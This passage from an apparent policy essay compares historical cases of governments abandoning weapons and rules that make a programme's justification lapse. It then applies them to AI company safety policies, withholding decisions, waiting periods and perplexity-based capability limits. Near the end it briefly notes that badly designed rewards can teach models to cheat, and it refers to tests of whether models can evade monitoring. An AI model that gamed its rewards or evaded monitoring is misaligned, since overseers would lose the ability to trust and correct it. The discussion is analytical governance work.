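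The change of purpose created a technical problem because each site depended on one large radar. This was adequate against a few Chinese missiles, but Soviet planners could aim at the radar first and leave the silos undefended. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little. In January 1971 Kissinger wrote privately that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

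Construction continued for more than four years after that. The ABM Treaty eventually left the United States with only the North Dakota site and its 100 interceptors. Ten Soviet missiles with ten warheads each would have used up all the interceptors, even if every one had destroyed a warhead. In 1973, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army to plan for reduced operations (Lang 2017, *SMDC History*). Safeguard became fully operational on 28 September 1975, and on the same day a House committee recommended closing it. Both chambers had voted to close it by November, and the mission ended on 10 February 1976. The government had spent nearly $6 billion, Brookings estimates. It removed the missiles but kept the long-range radar for early warning.

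Nixon later said that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, recalled that Nixon had said so shortly after the announcement. Spinardi found no conclusive evidence and doubts that this was Nixon's only motive, because Nixon kept pressing for the defence against China, the part that arms controllers in Congress disliked most. He would have had no need to make Safeguard harder to pass if he had wanted only something to trade.

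Spinardi asks why the $6 billion spent on Safeguard didn't create the path dependence that critics had feared in 1969. He compares Safeguard with British nuclear reprocessing, which long-term contracts made very hard to cancel. Safeguard had no such commitments, and the organisations that might have fought for it had lost interest. The Army was busy with Vietnam and Europe, its missile defence agency preferred a new design, and Bell Laboratories wanted no more contracts of this kind.

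The United States revived missile defence after leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, and began placing interceptors in Alaska and California. The government justified them as a defence against the small arsenals it expected North Korea and Iran to build, an argument similar to McNamara's about China in 1967. Spinardi attributes the revival more to the smaller threat than to better technology.

### What the four cases have in common

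The table compares the circumstances in which governments gave up each capability.

| Capability | Substitute available | Cost of keeping it | Head of government | Organised defenders | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear weapons | Little money, some public criticism | Nixon ordered the review and announced the result | Joint Chiefs, without much help from Congress | Soviet programme grew in secret |
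| South African bombs, 1990 | None, but the threat was fading | Isolation abroad | De Klerk ordered the study and the destruction | Almost none, because few people knew | No nuclear-armed rival in the region |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Accurate conventional weapons and long-range nuclear forces | Upkeep, and a risk of losing control | Bush and Gorbachev announced the cuts | Pentagon policy staff | Soviet Union reciprocated in eight days |
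| Safeguard, 1976 | Submarines and bombers that could retaliate | About 1,900 staff for one site | Nixon fought for it, and Ford signed the law ending it | Few, since the Army and its contractor had doubts | Soviet Union kept its Moscow defence |

Several of these features also appear in capabilities that survived. Submarines are a substitute for land-based missiles, but Ashton Carter could not use that argument to get the missiles removed in 1994. A president's personal involvement does not guarantee that a weapon will be given up either, since Nixon used his to save Safeguard in 1969 and to keep multiple warheads.

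Weak defenders could explain all four cases, but that explanation may partly rest on hindsight. The Pentagon's policy staff, for example, may seem weak only because Bush overruled them. A fair test would measure support beforehand, perhaps by counting the jobs, bases and senators tied to each weapon. By that measure, Safeguard was always easier to cancel than the land-based missiles, because it had one site in one state, while they have bases in three states and a repair centre in a fourth.

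These four cases refute the claim that a government which has spent billions on a weapon will always find a reason to keep it. They also suggest that a government can give up a weapon without a rival's promise to do the same, as Nixon did without one from the Soviets. But four cases, three of them American, cannot show how often governments give up a capability whose reason has failed. They also cannot be used to rank the causes, because the table has more possible causes than cases.

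None of the governments gave up everything. The United States kept its research on biological defences, its aircraft bombs and Safeguard's radar, and South Africa kept its uranium. Each of these either shortened the time needed to rebuild or served part of the old purpose, which probably made giving up the rest easier to accept.

### AI capabilities withdrawn by their makers

The clearest withdrawals in AI concern facial recognition. In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, protesters across the United States demanded police reform. IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two days later Amazon barred American police from using its face-matching software for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft then said it would not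 sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, when Congress had still not passed such a law. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than many people had understood. In 2023 journalists revealed that it had a contract with the British government for a system that would match faces for the police and immigration services. IBM replied that the system was not the general-purpose product it had given up and did not involve mass surveillance.

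The companies doubted that police would use the software fairly without a law, so the missing condition was legal. They did not argue that the software had failed to identify people. Amazon and Microsoft also kept the technology and continued to sell it to other customers, while police could still buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI. The work moved to another supplier, as it did when Google left Project Maven.

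In June 2022, Microsoft began to withdraw software meant to infer emotions, and traits such as age and gender, from a photograph of a person's face. This decision is a better match for the cases above because the company acknowledged that the claim behind the software had failed. It explained that scientists did not agree on what "emotions" are and that such inferences might not hold across different groups of people. Even then, Microsoft kept the function for some uses, including an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

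These were small products. No frontier developer or government is publicly known to have given up a frontier AI capability because its stated reason had failed. Developers often retire models, but they do so when they have a better one to sell. In 2026, Anthropic postponed a new model for six weeks but did not give up an old one.

The features in the table make such a case unlikely at present, because frontier models earn money and the only substitute for a company's best model is usually a rival's. The industry is also too young for the absence of cases to prove much. American biological weapons lasted about 26 years and the short-range nuclear weapons nearly 40. If each of four developers had a 1 in 30 chance every year of giving up a major capability for this reason, there would be a 51 per cent chance of seeing no case in five years.

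## Rules that make a justification expire

Nixon, de Klerk and Bush gave up weapons because each chose to reconsider them, and a president with other priorities could have kept them. Congress has sometimes tried to make such decisions depend less on one person's initiative by setting in advance when officials must reconsider a programme, or what would end it. AI companies have written similar clauses into their safety policies, and in the autumn of 2026 their leaders proposed stronger ones.

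### Three designs and who has to prove what

A sunset clause ends a programme on a fixed date unless somebody acts to continue it, so the people who want to keep the programme have to make the case for it. But the deadline is the same whether the programme is sound or pointless.

A review trigger lets a programme run until a measurable event, such as a cost passing a set limit, requires officials to review it. Until then, critics bear the burden of proof. After that, the burden shifts to supporters if the programme will stop unless officials renew it, and otherwise stays with critics.

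A rule can also name a finding that would end the programme. Only this kind of rule tests whether the justification still holds. But somebody has to establish the finding, usually a critic without access to the evidence, and the holder of the capability can set a standard of proof that is almost impossible to meet, as Groves did for the German bomb and British ministers did for Trident.

### Cost breaches in American weapons programmes

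The Nunn–McCurdy Act has imposed a review trigger on the Pentagon since the early 1980s. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a weapon's cost per unit rises too far above the estimate on record. A rise of 25 per cent over the current estimate, or 50 per cent over the original, is a critical breach.

Congress has had to strengthen the rule twice. The Pentagon could once avoid a breach by replacing an old estimate with a higher one, so in 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original estimate. In 2009 it reversed the burden of proof, so a programme with a critical breach now ends unless the defense secretary certifies, among other things, that the programme is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do.

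The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts 24 critical breaches and 13 less serious ones from 2007 to 2015. POGO, a watchdog group that wants a stricter law, found that the Act had ended only four programmes. If all four had critical breaches, that is one programme ended for every six critical breaches. Programmes can also breach repeatedly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a government count of 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, including four breaches by a single satellite system.

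Critical breaches fell from 18 in 2008–2011 to 5 in 2012–2015, after Congress reversed the burden of proof. Managers may have controlled costs better once a breach could end their programme, or the Pentagon may have started fewer large programmes. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

A low rate of cancellation does not prove that the reviews failed, because they are triggered by increases in average cost per unit, which can happen when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million for each unit. If the Pentagon buys 100, the average cost is $200 million. If it needs only 50, the average rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, smaller orders directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021, and more than half of the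 breaches in that period came during production. By then the government has already paid for development, so finishing is often the cheaper choice.

The opposite error, missing a weapon whose purpose has disappeared, matters more here. Such a weapon will never cause a cost breach if it stays on budget. The Sentinel missile program did cause a breach, but the review did not change the requirement for land-based missiles.

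### National emergencies that presidents keep renewing

In 1976 four old emergencies, one of them dating from 1933, still gave presidents special powers. That year Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended those powers after two years and makes every new emergency lapse after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

By 2025 presidents had declared roughly 90 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and about half were still in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency. In the yearly notices, presidents now explain that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. This justification,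 which replaced the original one, may be a good one because the emergency supports the legal arrangements over Iranian assets, but Congress did not pass the Act to manage assets.

Renewal becomes routine partly because it is easy. The president signs a notice, and no outsider has to agree that the emergency continues. Letting it lapse takes more courage. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that an emergency is over, and that ending it would gain 1 if the official is right and lose 20 if not. The expected result of ending it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, so the official renews. With these stakes, ending it makes sense only above about 95 per cent confidence. Nobody has much reason to gather the evidence that would raise the official's confidence that far, so the official can keep making the same defensible decision for decades.

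Other policies also come to depend on the emergency. Presidents use most emergencies to impose sanctions, and letting one lapse would unfreeze the money of people the government still wants to punish. So a president who thinks the original crisis is over will still renew the emergency.

Congress was supposed to consider ending each national emergency every six months, but it rarely did. The original National Emergencies Act let the two chambers end an emergency without the president, but the Supreme Court ruled votes of that kind unconstitutional in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. Both chambers voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency, with President Biden's signature, about a month before he had planned to end it.

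The Act put the burden of proof on the president on paper. In practice, opponents now need two-thirds of both chambers.

### Conditions in AI company policies

OpenAI included a bold clause of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

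The promise has a number and a time limit, which is more than most nuclear policies have. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to qualify and how close it is. By November 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and the two companies were still competing. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that companies should keep competing under shared safety standards. That view is reasonable, but it replaces the 2018 reasoning without mentioning the promise.

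Other clauses let a company loosen its safeguards when rivals lack them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

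OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to delay development if Anthropic judged that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The six-week delay of November 2026 fits that clause, since Anthropic was then in the lead.

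The companies attach some conditions to building AI, as well as to restraint. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But a company would stop building only on the basis of its own belief, whereas it can loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's release, which anyone can observe.

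Together, the clauses can also mean that nothing a company learns about its rivals would slow it down. Suppose a company builds frontier AI because a careless rival might do so first. If the rival turns out to be careless, the company has a reason to build faster and is allowed to relax its safeguards. If the rival turns out to be careful, the company has less reason to build, but only OpenAI's Charter calls for any change in response.

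Defenders of the loosening clauses are right that withholding a dangerous model prevents little harm if a similar one is already public. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and each small addition to the risk then helps the next company justify its own.

Thresholds in these policies have a related weakness when they don't specify a number in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its newest model had not crossed the second of its thresholds for biological weapons, but asked what score would have crossed it. He rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. METR's figure applied to a slightly later internal model, which gives Anthropic some defence. If the company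 had published a number beforehand, nobody would have had to argue about whether the model had reached it.

### Withholding cyber-capable models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, was the first prominent case of a company withholding a model to give defenders time. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, the model could have supplied attackers with unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so Anthropic wanted security firms to repair them first. Mowshowitz could recall only one earlier model that a developer had at first kept from the public, GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld because it didn't know what effects the model would have.

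The justification was specific, and the defenders' repairs supported it, but its end point was much vaguer. By Mowshowitz's account, wider access would depend on how the repairs went, with no set date or number of flaws to fix. He also asked who would decide whether to widen access.

In the end, public release depended on whether Anthropic trusted its filters, rather than on whether defenders had finished their repairs. By November the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, a more capable successor that Mowshowitz describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Nobody can say whether the original condition was met, because Anthropic never defined it precisely.

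On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Again, it didn't say how it would measure "better". Some vagueness was unavoidable in April, when nobody knew how quickly the repairs would go. But many security researchers already give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it, so a maker that wants more time has to ask. Anthropic could similarly have set a provisional date and explained any extension.

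### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report incidents, check that the company kept its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon said OpenAI would allow them too.

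Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each safety claim a company makes and publish the result. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissals in October may have made employees less willing to.

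Evaluators with this remit would probably not notice when a company's reason no longer held. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices "they claim to be following". A company could follow all of them even after its reason for training the next model had stopped being true. But Apollo's method would work just as well on the reasons if companies wrote them down as claims.

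Anthropic has published some figures that such a check could use. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 per cent. In one week in July, safety work received 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

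That last figure bears on Anthropic's oldest justification, that it must build frontier models to study their safety. It does not refute the claim, because somebody has to train a large model before anyone can examine it, and a single week may not be typical. But if the share fell every year while spending on training grew, safety research would explain less and less of what the company does. An evaluator could report that trend, and the company could say in advance what share would be too low.

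### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a company that trains a model that advances the frontier should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

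Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 30 per cent faster. A company would then need 60 days with the old model to do what it could do in 46 days with the new one, so it would lose 14 days per generation. Over nine generations, it would lose about four months.

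Amodei could reply that the wait is meant mainly to let people study each model before it helps to build another, and that he proposes other measures to slow progress. This is fair, but it means the decision depends on what the study finds. When the wait ends, a company may use the model unless an agency intervenes, so the people who want more time bear the burden of proof. The wait would reveal faults in the model but would not test whether the reason for building its successor still held.

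His other proposals go further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use, and wants regulators to be able to ban the release of a dangerous model. A rule on training runs would regularly give outsiders a chance to ask why a company needs its next model, although the assessments he proposes would cover only how dangerous the model would be.

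Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would hold this power. He also thinks rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents. Amodei partly answers the second objection. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz reports with approval. The first objection is harder to answer while so much depends on an official's judgement, and it is a good reason to base decisions on published measurements.

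The objection about China is that a slowdown would lose the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. The gap might therefore hardly change if American companies held back each new model. Slowing research itself would use up some of the lead, but probably not all of it. These are one analyst's estimates, but unlike the demand to stay as far ahead as possible, they give officials something to re-examine every few months.

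Anthropic's delay to its next model comes closest to a rule that puts the burden on the builder. The company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. However, Anthropic alone will decide whether that work is good enough for training to go ahead, and UA.News reports that smaller research projects have continued in the meantime.

### A shared measure of capability

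On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure, perplexity, on which companies could base common limits. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. With natural logarithms, those losses are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options. He expects more new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about two options, but does not know what they will be.

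He proposed that developers commit to staying within a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November Altman and Brockman endorsed the approach, with perplexity used alongside other tests. Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would stay in force until the companies showed they had reached the milestone, so the burden of proof would remain with them.

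But the rule is not finished. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would lie, who would verify it or what would follow a breach. OpenAI gives one good reason for wanting a shared standard. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, losing competitive ground without knowing whether others were doing the same.

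Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports how he compared loss with an index of capability, on which a higher score is better.

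| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously.

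Kaplan also warned that developers could game the loss figure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors and a waiting period before internal use. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning and is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI does not propose using it alone, so he and Kaplan disagree mostly about how much weight to give it.

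Computing power, which some existing rules use as a trigger, is also a flawed measure. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one that took more. Lawmakers chose that threshold when it seemed to separate the most capable models from the rest, but better training methods have since weakened the link between computing power and capability. A trigger can outlast the conditions it was based on, as a weapon can, so legislators need to review triggers too.

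The published loss figures may prove more useful than the limits for detecting when a justification has lapsed. When a company says it must hurry because a rival is close behind, regular, comparable figures from every developer would let others check how close the rival is. Such figures do not exist yet. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot obtain, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Microsoft's AI chief objecting that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.
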